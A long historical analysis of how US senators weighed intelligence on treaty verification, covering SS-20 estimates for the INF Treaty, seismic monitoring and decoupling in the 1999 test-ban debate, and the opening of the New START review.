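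US negotiators had recognised the reload problem years earlier. A government history of the talks, circulated by Staples (1988) in *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"*, describes a Soviet offer of August 1983 to destroy missiles above a proposed limit. The United States refused when it became clear that Moscow would destroy only one missile for each surplus launcher and could stockpile as many others as it liked. The INF Treaty closed this gap on paper by banning the missiles as well as the launchers. Its success then depended on knowing the number of missiles, which satellites were worst at counting.

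The draft NIE's figure of 950 was a compromise. According to Samuel, more than half of the analysts in the working group had to accept an estimate of this kind. The figure is also exactly halfway between the CIA's 700 and the top of the DIA's range. A senator could easily take 950 for the best single reading of the evidence, when some analysts had assumed few reloads and others had assumed at least one per launcher.

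Analysts also disagreed about two SS-20 bases, Verkhnyaya Salda and Yurya, that the Soviet Union appeared to have converted between 1984 and 1987 for the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Samuel reported that 36 SS-20s had disappeared from view during the conversion. The Soviet Union might have moved them elsewhere, or kept them at the bases in the longer canisters and garages associated with the SS-25. The negotiators had partly dealt with the second possibility. For the first three years, the United States could ask the Soviet Union six times a year to expose all the missiles and launchers at an SS-25 base to satellites. This would help analysts identify missiles at a known base, but not find those in an unknown warehouse.

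The agencies' past records gave senators only limited guidance. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes large underestimates in the 1960s. In 1966, for example, US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 800 to 1,200 intercontinental missiles by 1976, but it had 1,601. Later errors were mostly overestimates. In every year from 1978 to 1985, even the lowest US estimate of Soviet long-range warheads was too high. According to the same history, institutional interests influenced the CIA less than they influenced the military services, though that judgment should be discounted somewhat because the CIA published it. Still, the record of overestimates was a reason not to assume that the highest SS-20 figure was the safest one to use.

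### Pressure on the Defense Intelligence Agency

Samuel reported that Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, met Leonard Perroots, the director of the DIA, in late January 1988. Unnamed sources said Perroots was asked to lower the SS-20 estimate. One of them said it was an order, and that Perroots was told he might be blamed for embarrassing the administration and endangering the treaty. Perroots reportedly refused because no new intelligence had cast doubt on the DIA's figure, and the meeting ended without a decision.

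This account rests on one newspaper's anonymous sources, who may have wanted to damage the treaty. The article also places the meeting on both a Thursday and a Friday. The article is good evidence that somebody in the government was unhappy about the estimate, but weaker evidence that anyone ordered it changed. It is normal to ask an agency to explain why its number is so far from another agency's, but asking it to change the number because of a coming Senate vote would have made the estimate useless to senators.

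Intelligence estimates had come under political pressure before. According to the CIA history, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird objected in 1969 to a paragraph in a draft estimate, which concluded that Moscow could not feasibly gain the ability to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. CIA Director Richard Helms removed the paragraph, and the State Department's intelligence bureau restored it as a dissent. Dissents offered the same protection against such pressure in 1988, if Perroots held firm and senators read the full estimate, not just its majority figure.

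### Webster's closed testimony

Webster testified about the treaty behind closed doors. A briefing file for the early February hearings, released as the CIA's *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988), gave him replies to Bernard Rogers, the former NATO commander, who argued that removing American missiles from Europe would weaken deterrence. It also included a 1985 letter in which Jesse Helms complained to Reagan that the CIA consistently underestimated the Soviet Union and might have a "pro-Soviet bias". Agency staff thought Helms might use the hearing to attack the CIA's competence and objectivity.

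An estimate of missile production could have helped settle the argument about reloads, because it would be based on factory output rather than on what launchers could fire. But the CIA withheld at least ten pages when it released the file in 2012, and the released pages contain no production figure.

The replies to Rogers also show how hard it was for Webster to avoid policy. The draft answer deferred to Crowe and Carlucci on whether NATO's deterrent was adequate, but then reported that European officials saw more danger in failing to ratify the treaty than in ratifying it. Describing allies' views is normal intelligence work, but in this hearing it was also an argument for ratification.

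### Would a hidden force decay?

The administration's main reply to Helms was that, whichever SS-20 count was correct, hidden missiles would not remain a militarily significant force. Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, acknowledged a week after the signing that the United States could not guarantee to find every hidden missile. He said that only a right to inspect anywhere at any time would offer hope of that, and that the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on its territory. But he argued that the Soviet Union could not keep a hidden force militarily significant without testing the missiles, training troops to use them and maintaining bases for them, all of which would be noticed.

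Carlucci likewise told senators that hidden missiles would quickly lose their military value because nobody could test them. Caspar Weinberger, Carlucci's predecessor, did not claim to know whether Moscow had extra missiles and said nobody had called the verification perfect. Weinberger expected some Soviet cheating, and Helms answered that the Soviets would cheat to stay in practice.

If the reply is right, the starting count matters less each year. If 10 percent of a hidden force became unusable annually, 300 missiles would shrink to about 105 after ten years. Over the same period, the difference between the CIA's implied 50 hidden missiles and the DIA's implied maximum of 550 would fall from 500 to about 174. At 20 percent a year, it would fall to about 54. These rates are only illustrations, because neither Nitze nor Carlucci specified how fast the missiles would decay. The argument depends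 heavily on what Carlucci meant by "quickly", and it offers little protection for the first few years after the ban.

The ban on flight tests was the strongest part of the reply, since a missile that flies thousands of kilometres is hard to hide. The treaty allowed each side to destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them, but it prohibited encoding the data from those launches. The points about training and bases were weaker because the Soviet Union could legally keep building the SS-25 and training crews for it. The SS-25 was also a mobile missile, and its first stage was very similar to the SS-20's, so some of the same skills and workshops would presumably have been useful for hidden SS-20s.

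But the SS-25 also made cheating less attractive. Thomas Halsted, a former spokesman for the US arms control agency, pointed out in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* that it could hit any target within reach of an SS-20. He asked why Moscow would pay to hide the banned missile when it could openly buy more of the permitted one. Washington had stopped observing the SALT II limits, he noted, which left Moscow free to do the same. The availability of the SS-25 is a better reason to doubt that a large hidden force existed than the claim that such a force would decay. But if SS-25s could replace SS-20s, the ban removed less of the threat to Europe than the treaty's supporters suggested. The argument would also be weaker under START, which was then being negotiated, because a hidden SS-20 would be worth more once long-range missiles were scarce.

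How much a hidden force would matter also depends on what it is compared with. The 300 extra missiles implied by the draft NIE could carry 900 warheads, less than a tenth of the more than 10,000 strategic weapons that Halsted attributed to each side. But 900 is more than half of the 1,667 Soviet warheads that Foreign Relations Committee staff estimated the treaty would remove from front-line service. Nitze and Carlucci were thinking about the whole military balance, while Helms was thinking about what the treaty would achieve.

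Reliability might not matter much if Moscow used hidden missiles to threaten Europe in a crisis. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* warned that revealing a sudden increase in Soviet nuclear forces during a crisis would be highly destabilising, and European governments might not assume that the missiles had decayed. But Moscow would be admitting that it had broken the treaty, and it already had thousands of other weapons that could threaten Europe. This use of hidden missiles is possible, but the gain hardly seems worth years of concealment.

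The remaining safeguard was detection, but Samuel reported that US intelligence would have only about a 20 percent chance of detecting any one illegally deployed SS-20. If the Soviet Union scattered 300 of them separately, the United States would almost certainly find at least one. If it kept all 300 in five depots, each with the same 20 percent chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one depot would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The number of hiding places would therefore matter more than the number of missiles. Nitze's argument is strong on one point, however, because missiles in depots would be less ready for war, and the Soviet Union would have to give up military usefulness for secrecy.

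### The Intelligence Committee's review

The Senate Intelligence Committee began studying the treaty before the negotiations ended. According to its 1989 report, it held 15 closed hearings and 17 recorded staff briefings. It reviewed more than 250 intelligence documents, some several hundred pages long, along with about 3,000 pages of testimony and 300 written answers. The formal hearings ran from the end of February through the spring of 1988.

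The Defense Department told the committee how much cheating it would consider militarily significant. Intelligence officials described their equipment, the gaps in it and the Soviet Union's reasons to cheat or comply. Counterintelligence experts discussed the risk, often ignored in the public debate, that Soviet inspectors in the United States might spy. The 350-page classified report that followed also judged how well the United States could monitor future missile treaties.

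The agencies had a chance to comment on the committee's assessment of them. The CIA's *SSCI Draft Report* (1988) records that on 20 March the agency returned one of 12 numbered copies, marked with technical corrections, and gave the committee notes explaining them. This would have reduced factual errors, but it also meant that the committee relied on the CIA both for evidence and to check the draft.

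The Intelligence Committee gave the Foreign Relations Committee unclassified "key findings" before the latter reported the treaty to the Senate. The U.S. Senate's *The INF Treaty Monitoring and Verification Capabilities* (1988), a public report, followed on 21 April. It was nine pages long, while the classified report was about 350. In its later account, the Intelligence Committee identified three crucial problems that it had helped resolve. The administration had to pay for better intelligence collection, the treaty had to make clear which types of missile it banned, and inspectors needed clearer rights at a missile plant in the Soviet city of Votkinsk. The committee did not list the need for an agreed count of SS-20s among these problems.

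### From doubts to demands

Supporters of the treaty shared some of the critics' worries about monitoring, but responded by asking for better monitoring. Robert Dole, the Senate's Republican leader, supported ratification and said intelligence officials had promised they could monitor the treaty with adequate resources. That condition was important because a working group had warned the Director of Central Intelligence in December 1986 that the ability to find and track mobile missiles was limited and needed significant improvement. A satellite that could have helped was still on the ground, because the United States had lost a space shuttle that year and had no other rocket able to launch it.

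In January 1988 the administration was already planning to ask Congress for extra monitoring money, according to a CIA document. The Intelligence Committee went further and obtained a commitment to pay for additional technical collection. It wanted enough capacity to monitor both the INF Treaty and possible later treaties, because the same satellites and analysts would have to cover them all. As with SALT II, part of the case for ratification therefore rested on equipment that the United States had not yet built or launched.

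Helms tried to use procedural rules to slow the treaty. The 1977 law under which Warnke had reported on SALT II required a similar verification report on the INF Treaty, and the arms control agency had not finished it when the hearings began. Helms asked the Foreign Relations Committee not to complete its work until the report arrived. William Burns, the nominee to lead the agency, agreed that the report was necessary and promised to speed it up.

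The most serious dispute was about inspections. The United States had wanted to inspect almost any place where the Soviet Union could keep a banned missile. US intelligence and military officials then objected to giving Soviet inspectors the same access. In November 1987 the administration briefly proposed letting each side keep a secret list of places it could refuse to open. Some US negotiators worried that Moscow would put too many places on its list, and the Soviet side dismissed the idea. The final treaty allowed inspections only at listed sites, 128 Soviet and 30 American.

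Inspectors could visit these sites at the start to check the declared numbers and again after the missiles had gone. The National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains that they could also return at short notice, under a quota that shrank over 13 years. These visits could not settle Helms's question about the number of SS-20s, because a government hiding missiles would keep them somewhere else. But they made it harder to cheat at the old bases, which would push a hidden force into places with less equipment and fewer trained crews. The inspections therefore supported the argument about decay.

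At Votkinsk, however, the United States could watch for new production. The plant had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling SS-25s, so a banned missile might have left in a container that looked legal. Each side could station 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's plants for 13 years. Soviet negotiators first offered to let inspectors look inside every thirtieth canister. The Americans wanted random checks, and the two sides agreed that canisters could be opened up to eight times a year.

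By spring the two governments disagreed about what the inspectors could do. The Intelligence Committee wanted an unambiguous right to inspect SS-25 missiles as they left Votkinsk. On 9 May its chair, David Boren (D-Oklahoma), and vice chair, William Cohen (R-Maine), left a closed meeting dissatisfied with the administration's assurances. The Los Angeles Times' *INF Treaty in Trouble* reported that they would ask Senate leaders to delay the floor debate until the two governments had settled the dispute. Robert Byrd had tentatively planned to open the debate that Wednesday.

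This gave the senators considerable influence, because Reagan wanted the treaty approved before his upcoming meeting with Gorbachev in Moscow. Leaders of the Intelligence and Armed Services committees met administration officials and helped write the US negotiating statement on inspections. The Soviet Union accepted a clarification of the inspection rights, and the two sides also clarified which types of missile the treaty banned. Boren and Cohen had treated weak monitoring as a problem to fix before the vote. That approach worked for inspections at the plant gate, where both sides could agree on who would open which canister, but it could not produce an agreed count of missiles that might already be in storage.

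The Senate approved the treaty on 27 May, and it came into force on 1 June. Five senators voted against it, including Helms and Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat who sat on the Intelligence Committee.

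## The test ban in 1999 and the view that a limit must be checkable at its own threshold

Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. The INF Treaty had banned missiles, which last for years and which a satellite might photograph on any clear day. The test ban prohibited nuclear explosions, which last less than a second and usually happen deep underground. It also set no minimum size, so an explosion equal to one ton of TNT would break the treaty just as one equal to a million tons would.

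Both sides in the Senate accepted that the United States could detect large tests and might miss very small ones. Opponents concluded that the Senate should reject a limit that the country could not check at its exact threshold. Richard Shelby, the Alabama Republican who chaired the Intelligence Committee, took this view in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000), saying he was not confident that the United States could detect "any and all nuclear explosions prohibited under the treaty".

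By Warnke and Nitze's standard, missing a few explosions would matter only if they changed the military balance. C. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design US nuclear weapons, gave the Senate a reason to be stricter. He said the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it kept scrupulously to zero while others experimented up to the threshold of detection. On this argument, a higher limit could be safer than a lower one. If every country could legally test up to one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) and monitors could detect tests of that size, a country would gain little by cheating.

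The meaning of "zero" was also in dispute, and better sensors could not settle that. Six former defence secretaries pointed out, in a letter printed in the Congressional Record (1999), that the treaty did not define a nuclear test explosion. The zero-yield standard was an American declaration, which *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament* (Spring, 1999) dated to August 1995. The United States accepted "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material but produce no nuclear explosion. Shelby cited evidence that Russia also intended to carry out "hydronuclear" tests, which release a tiny amount of nuclear energy, and that it did not believe the treaty banned them.

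### From yield to magnitude

An underground explosion sends only a few percent of its energy through the earth as seismic waves. Seismologists express the size of those waves as a magnitude, and each whole step means ten times as much ground movement. For hard rock in regions that carry the waves well, a common formula is:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The treaty provided for an International Monitoring System of about 320 stations. Most of the argument concerned its seismic stations, which were designed to detect any event of magnitude 4 or more worldwide. The formula puts an explosion of that magnitude at about 0.25 kilotons. The seismologist Lynn Sykes, a supporter of the treaty, estimated 0.2 to 0.5 kilotons for much of Russia, India and North Korea. For regions that carry seismic waves poorly, Sykes (2000), in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during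 the Senate Debate*, estimated 0.8 to a few kilotons.

The United States had additional sensors of its own and a separate goal, set by a presidential directive. The goal was to identify hidden tests of "about a few kilotons" across broad areas of the globe and attribute them to a country, both with high confidence. Tests of that size are still thousands of times larger than a one-ton test.

After detecting a signal, monitors still have to determine what caused it. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, while an explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the two usually produce different patterns of waves. When the event is small, only a few stations may pick up enough of the pattern to tell them apart. Mine blasts are even harder to distinguish from nuclear tests because they are also explosions. Sykes reported that chemical explosions of 25 and 100 tons in Kazakhstan registered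 magnitudes of about 3.1 and 3.6.

A country could also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called "decoupling". An explosion packed tightly in rock crushes and melts its surroundings. In a big enough cavity, most of the energy heats the gas inside, and the walls flex and spring back. In 1960 the physicists Edward Teller and Albert Latter told Congress that this could weaken the signal by a factor of 300, and by as much as 2,000 with carbon in the cavity. Later estimates fell to 70. In the 0.38-kiloton American Sterling test of 1966, the factor was about 70 for low-frequency waves and less than 20 for high-frequency ones.

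Take a test of 5 kilotons, a yield that the physicist Richard Garwin thought a new nuclear state might want for its weapons:

- Without muffling: 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(5) = 4.97
- Muffled by a factor of 20: 4.97 − log₁₀(20) = 3.67
- Muffled by a factor of 70: 4.97 − log₁₀(70) = 3.12

The unmuffled test would shake the ground almost ten times as hard as the weakest event the network had to detect. Both muffled tests would fall below the design threshold, in the same range as the chemical explosions in Kazakhstan. Sykes argued that the actual network, helped by other stations, could detect events down to about magnitude 3 in the parts of Russia with thick salt deposits, where a large cavity would be easiest to make. That would be just enough to detect the test in the worst case.

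To fully muffle a 5-kiloton explosion at a depth of 820 metres in salt, the cheater would first have to make a spherical cavity with a radius of at least 43 metres, large enough to hold the Statue of Liberty and its pedestal. Dissolving that much salt, about 333,000 cubic metres, takes roughly seven times as much water, and the cheater would have to dispose of the brine secretly. In hard rock, radioactive gas could escape through cracks and reach air samplers.

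Sykes knew of no muffled nuclear test in hard rock and only one Soviet test in salt. That 1976 explosion, of 8 to 10 kilotons, was partly muffled by a cavity left by an earlier 64-kiloton explosion. It still had a seismic magnitude of 4.06, and many stations recorded it. So few tests cannot show that muffling would fail, but a government planning to cheat would have almost no experience to rely on.

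### The 150-kiloton limit of 1990

Nine years earlier, the Senate had accepted a test limit that the United States could not check exactly. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, but it remained unratified for 16 years, largely because American estimates of Soviet yields were too uncertain. In June 1990 the two governments signed new rules that allowed inspections of tests above 35 kilotons. For tests above 50 kilotons, each side could also measure the shock wave with instruments near the explosion.

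The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) judged that the United States could now monitor the 150-kiloton limit sufficiently. The committee acknowledged that the Soviet Union could test slightly above the limit without the United States being certain of it, but US experts could not think of a reason for doing so. To exceed the limit significantly, the Soviet Union would need a long, costly and risky programme. One scenario involved setting off a 300-kiloton explosion in a cavity large enough to make its signal look like that of a 35-kiloton one. Digging the cavity would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

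This treaty would also have failed Shelby's test, since the United States could not detect every violation. But under the limit considered in 1990, both countries could legally test at 150 kilotons, so a test at 160 would have taught a cheater little more. Under a limit of zero, even a small explosion gives the cheater a kind of data that a complying country cannot collect at all. The opponents' demand for precision was therefore more reasonable for the test ban than it would have been in 1990, though this does not settle whether the extra data would be worth much.

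The committee also had far better material in 1990. It had asked the DCI for a formal assessment in 1988 and received a technical analysis in 1989 and an NIE in July 1990. At its request, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told the DCI how much evasion would be militarily significant, and the Energy Department assessed what such evasion would require. The committee's classified report ran to more than 100 pages. The committee's staff director was George Tenet, who had become DCI by the time senators debated the test ban.

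John Glenn, whose doubts had mattered so much in the SALT II debate, supported the report and added a plan to ban tests in stages. The two countries would first lower the limit to about 15 kilotons, then reduce it in steps to 1 kiloton, and finally ban all tests. Before each step, they would have to show they could monitor the next limit. The 1996 treaty went directly to a full ban, so senators had to judge the hardest limit to monitor without having seen the intermediate ones work.

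### The false alarm of August 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a small disturbance near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia has its nuclear test site. Within about an hour, computers at an international data centre in Virginia located it at sea, more than 60 miles from the island. Two days later, the CIA nevertheless warned in a secret alert that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test.

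*U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) reconstructs what went wrong. The CIA was already suspicious because Russia's atomic energy minister had recently visited the site and satellite photographs showed technicians lowering test equipment into the ground. One analyst called the activity "a dead ringer" for earlier nuclear tests. But a plane with radiation detectors had flown downwind on 14 August and found nothing.

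An interagency committee chaired by the CIA then discarded the signals from Russia and Sweden because it thought the sensors there were poorly calibrated. It decided that the event was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. The alert left out this uncertainty and placed the event at the site, giving the coordinates of an old nuclear test. Washington complained to the Russian ambassador, and on 27 August the administration publicly said the event had "explosive characteristics".

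Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on 21 August that the event was offshore, and British scientists later compared it to an earlier earthquake in the same sea. By early September the interagency committee agreed that the event was at sea and had nothing to do with the test site. In October Tenet asked a former deputy director of the CIA and three outside scientists to review the case. The CIA released a public statement on their findings on 4 November. It said the event was "almost certainly" unconnected with the site and was not nuclear, but that experts could not tell from the seismic data whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. One of the panel's scientists, Eugene Herrin, had already told the Washington Post that it was an earthquake. A Columbia University collection includes the CIA statement and Smith's reporting.

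Estimates of the yield implied by such a signal also varied. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence on Russian and Chinese Nuclear Testing Activities, 1990-2000*, gave a magnitude of 3.2 and said this was consistent with a yield of 100 to 1,000 tons. Sykes estimated the yield at about 50 tons if the event had been an unmuffled nuclear test.

Supporters of the treaty could point out that the international network had correctly located a very small event within an hour. The Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* argued that the episode demonstrated effective verification. Opponents could reply that the US government had taken more than ten weeks to withdraw its suspicion. The supporters have the stronger argument about the sensors, because the main mistakes were in how analysts selected and reported the data.

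But Tenet's panel agreed that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments on the island in mid-August. Moscow said they involved no nuclear fission, and they produced no seismic signal that could be used to check this claim. The panel acknowledged that tests "with very low yields" are difficult to identify. Monitoring a zero-yield ban depends on telling such experiments apart from very small nuclear explosions.

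### What senators had in October 1999

On 30 September 1999, Trent Lott, the Senate's Republican leader, abruptly scheduled a vote on the treaty. Three days later, the Washington Post reported on its front page that the CIA had concluded it could not monitor low-level Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance. Russia had carried out what might have been nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya twice in September, and the CIA's data were not good enough to establish firmly whether they were. According to Sykes's summary of the article, congressional staff had received a briefing on this assessment before Lott called the vote.

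John Podesta, Clinton's White House chief of staff, acknowledged on television that there had been a problem with monitoring low-level tests and said the treaty would make monitoring easier, RFE/RL reported. A White House spokesman made the same argument in a Voice of America report (Tate, 1999). The leak was less of a reversal than it seemed, because the CIA had acknowledged much the same difficulty two years earlier in its public statement on Tenet's panel.

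Sykes later examined one of the suspected dates, 23 September. The seismic network detected nothing from the test site that day, although it could have detected events as small as magnitude 1.84. He calculated that an unmuffled explosion could have been no larger than about one ton, and that even a fully muffled one was unlikely to have exceeded 15 tons. This does not contradict the leaked assessment, because the CIA could be unable to say whether an explosion was nuclear even if seismologists were confident that it was tiny. Suspicion continued after the vote, and the Congressional Research Service (2001) still listed September 1999 as the date of a possible Russian test.

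The formal intelligence estimate, an NIE titled *Monitoring the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Over the Next 10 Years*, was more than two years old. It dated from July 1997, before the false alarm. Shelby could not disclose its contents but called it "not encouraging". He said it identified credible ways to evade the treaty, and that new information would probably make the next estimate more pessimistic. John Warner, the Virginia Republican who chaired the Armed Services Committee, told the Senate that US intelligence had decided on its own initiative to write a new estimate. It would be ready after the vote, late that year or early the next.

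The Intelligence Committee wrote no report on the treaty. Its vice chair, Nebraska Democrat Bob Kerrey, regretted that it had held only one two-hour hearing. The Armed Services Committee heard CIA and laboratory experts in closed session on 5 October, and Warner said much of their information dated from the previous 18 months. General John Gordon, Tenet's deputy, also gave secret testimony. The public therefore learned about the CIA's current view mainly from unnamed officials and from senators who disagreed about what it meant.

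Shelby concluded from the week's testimony that adequate monitoring was impossible. Kerrey cited Gordon's testimony to argue the opposite, that the United States could "effectively monitor and verify" the treaty. Both may have reported the evidence accurately, since Shelby was asking whether the agencies could find every banned explosion, and Kerrey was asking whether they could find every one that threatened US security.

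### How senators used the assessment

Some opponents made much stronger claims than the leaked assessment. On 8 October Lott cited Larry Turnbull, the chief scientist of the intelligence community's Arms Control Intelligence Staff, who considered muffling credible for many countries. Lott said muffling could make a 70-kiloton test look like a 1-kiloton test, which the treaty's network could not detect. Jesse Helms, by then chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, made a similar claim about a 60-kiloton test.

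By the formula above, a 70-kiloton test muffled by a factor of 70 would register about magnitude 4.0, at the network's design threshold. But the cavity's volume must grow in proportion to the yield, so at the same depth as the 5-kiloton cavity, one for a 70-kiloton test would have to be more than 200 metres across. Two days before Lott spoke, two American societies for geophysics and seismology had said that such schemes were credible only for countries with extensive testing experience, and only up to a few kilotons. Sykes noted that nobody challenged the larger figures during the debate.

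Bob Smith of New Hampshire, an independent who had left the Republican Party that July, cited press reports that the CIA could not verify certain tests that might be under way. He also said of North Korea, Libya, Iran, Iraq and China that "we cannot verify anything they are doing", according to the Congressional Record. The leaked assessment concerned low-level Russian tests and did not support so broad a claim.

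Warner made a more careful argument. He accepted that honest experts disagreed about monitoring and about whether US weapons would stay reliable without tests. He said this left "a reasonable doubt", and that the Senate should not approve the treaty unless the case for it was beyond reasonable doubt. But a frank intelligence estimate will nearly always leave some doubt. Warner had sat on the Intelligence Committee in 1990, when it accepted that the Soviet Union could slightly exceed 150 kilotons without being certain to be detected. He could reasonably say that a permanent ban at zero posed greater risks, but that argument is as much about the stakes as about monitoring.

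Joseph Biden, now the senior Democrat on Foreign Relations, proposed a different standard of proof. He quoted Abraham Lincoln's advice to ask whether a measure has more evil than good in it. A Republican leader had quoted the same advice when supporting the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests. Biden admitted that the test ban was imperfect but thought its benefits clearly outweighed its risks. By this standard, the low chance of detecting tiny tests was one of several drawbacks to weigh against the benefits.

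Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, publicly opposed the treaty. In a statement quoted in an article that opponents put in the Congressional Record, he said the Senate had to make "hard judgments about the likely outcomes of treaties". According to the article, a two-thirds majority was inconceivable without him.

Carl Levin, the senior Democrat on Armed Services, argued that the treaty was safe by quoting in full an answer from William Cohen, the Secretary of Defense. Cohen conceded that some hidden tests would escape detection, but said that national security did not require the United States to find them all, and that it would detect tests of the number and size that could undermine its nuclear deterrent. Warner quoted the concession to argue that the treaty was flawed. Cohen had been a Republican senator and vice chair of the Intelligence Committee when it issued the 1990 report, and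 his reasoning in 1999 was much like the report's.

### The case that tiny tests hardly matter

Supporters argued first that the tests most likely to escape detection were the least useful. Garwin told the Foreign Relations Committee that a country could not be confident in a hydrogen bomb without testing at around 10 kilotons. Sykes reported that the most common yields in American tests from 1980 to 1984 were between 7 and 20 kilotons. Only about 5 percent of the tests were below 1 kiloton, and most of those were done to study the effects of explosions. Soviet tests clustered near 20 kilotons. If small tests had been nearly as useful as larger ones, both countries would presumably have used them more.

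The benefit also depended on who was cheating. Experienced countries such as Russia might manage to hide a small test but would learn relatively little from it. Countries with no experience had more to learn but were less likely to contain a muffled explosion successfully. The Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* reported that a National Academy of Sciences panel, which began work after the vote, reached a similar conclusion. A new nuclear state might not need to test at all, since the United States had not tested the Hiroshima design before using it. Shelby used this to argue that the ban would not stop North Korea, Iran or Iraq from building a bomb. But it also means that better detection of tiny tests would do little to prevent a crude first weapon.

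Kidder, Sykes and von Hippel wrote in *False Fears About a Test Ban* (1999) that opponents had been raising the same objection about small secret tests for 40 years. But the supporters' reply had gaps. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had written in 1997 that the United States would once have used tests "in the kiloton range" to investigate certain problems in existing weapons. In the same letter, which Biden read to the Senate, Hecker said that scientists had solved these problems without testing, according to the Congressional Record. Even so, the letter showed that tests of about a kiloton could be useful to an experienced country, and a muffled 1-kiloton test might register a seismic magnitude of only 2.6.

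John Vessey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs who opposed the treaty, likewise thought the United States could keep its weapons modern with very few tests, probably "relatively low-yield" ones. Small tests might matter even more for a country designing small weapons. The Post had reported that Russia wanted a new low-yield weapon, and in a July 1999 paper the CIA asked whether Russia was developing new warheads at Novaya Zemlya. Cohen's assurance about the nuclear deterrent did not directly address such battlefield weapons. For tests of a few tons, however, Sykes argued convincingly that Russia could learn nothing it could not learn from the subcritical experiments the treaty allowed.

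Supporters also argued that the treaty would improve monitoring. Levin said it would create a network of stations in 90 countries, and Kerrey counted 31 stations in Russia alone. The United States would want to know about foreign nuclear tests whether or not it joined the treaty. A Pentagon official quoted by Sykes described joining the network as buying into a big system "at 25 cents on the dollar".

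Shelby doubted that the network would help much. He said it would not be complete for eight to ten years and was not designed to detect muffled tests. He also feared that other countries might use its weaker data to dispute better American evidence. Sykes replied that the seismic stations were already largely complete across the northern part of the world, including the area around Novaya Zemlya. The false alarm of 1997 supports Sykes on the quality of the data, since the international centre was right and the CIA was wrong.

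Supporters had a weaker case on on-site inspections. An inspection would need approval from 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council. Shelby warned that the evidence could vanish during the delay, and that the inspected country could exclude American inspectors and put some areas off limits. The treaty also could not take effect until 44 named countries had ratified it, and only 23 had. A vote in favour would therefore not have given the United States an immediate right to inspect a Russian test site, though the possibility of inspections might still deter cheating later.

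### The vote

In 1988 senators had used their doubts about the INF Treaty to obtain clearer inspection rights and more money for monitoring. In 1999 the Senate unanimously adopted an agreement for the test ban debate that allowed only one amendment from each party's leader. Levin complained that senators could not attach the conditions they normally used to improve a treaty. He, Warner and others wanted to postpone the vote, but Helms insisted that Clinton first withdraw the treaty in writing and agree that the Senate would not consider it again during his presidency.

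On 13 October the Senate voted 55–45, along party lines, to return to the treaty. According to the Congressional Record, Lott said that the floor debate would last about 15 or 16 hours, more than most recent treaties had received. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, disputed this, contrasting the couple of days spent on the test ban with the 23 days of committee hearings and nine days of floor debate on the INF Treaty. Republicans pointed out that Democrats had spent two years demanding a vote.

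That evening the Senate defeated the treaty by 48 votes to 51, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons* (2002). The six former defence secretaries had mainly emphasised the danger that American weapons would become less reliable without testing, and many senators shared that concern. The vote therefore does not show how many senators would have rejected the treaty over monitoring alone.

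## New START in 2010 and the view that a treaty should be compared with having none

Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. The 1991 START treaty had expired four months earlier, ending its inspections. By the time the Senate voted in December, American inspectors had not visited a Russian missile base for more than a year. Supporters of SALT II and the test ban had already argued that monitoring would be harder without a treaty. In 2010 senators could see this happening, and supporters of New START made that argument their main answer to doubts about monitoring.

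At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 17 June 2010, published as *The New START and the Implications for National Security* (2011), Secretary of State Hillary Clinton compared the treaty with having none. She said the choice was between this treaty and "no on-the-ground verification" of Russia's strategic forces. John McCain, the committee's senior Republican, considered whether the treaty was good enough. He needed to be confident that it was verifiable, and expected to know more once Congress received the new National Intelligence Estimate.

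### One estimate and two readings

US intelligence agencies finished drafting the NIE in June, and the Senate Intelligence Committee received it on 30 June. The day before, seven Republicans on the Foreign Relations Committee had complained in a letter that the Senate still did not have it. The Intelligence Committee questioned senior intelligence officials about the estimate at a hearing in July, then sent them more than 70 written questions. Its staff attended more than a dozen meetings and briefings on the treaty. Senators had a current NIE almost six months before they voted, whereas in 1999 the latest one on the test ban was more than two years old.

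The estimate was classified, so the public knows of it only second-hand. Senators disclosed its subject, its dates and the conclusions they drew from it. Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, wrote an unclassified letter about the military significance of Russian cheating, which he said drew on the estimate. In November, The Washington Times (2010), citing unnamed sources, reported that the estimate called for more investment in satellite surveillance to check Russian compliance. None of these accounts gives the agencies' confidence grades for particular provisions.

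Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told the newspaper that it was no surprise the agencies wanted more resources, and that this did not affect the finding that the treaty was "effectively verifiable". But that finding came from the administration, and Rose Gottemoeller (2010), who had led the US negotiating team, had warned senators in July not to confuse the State Department's assessment of verifiability with the intelligence agencies' confidence in their monitoring.

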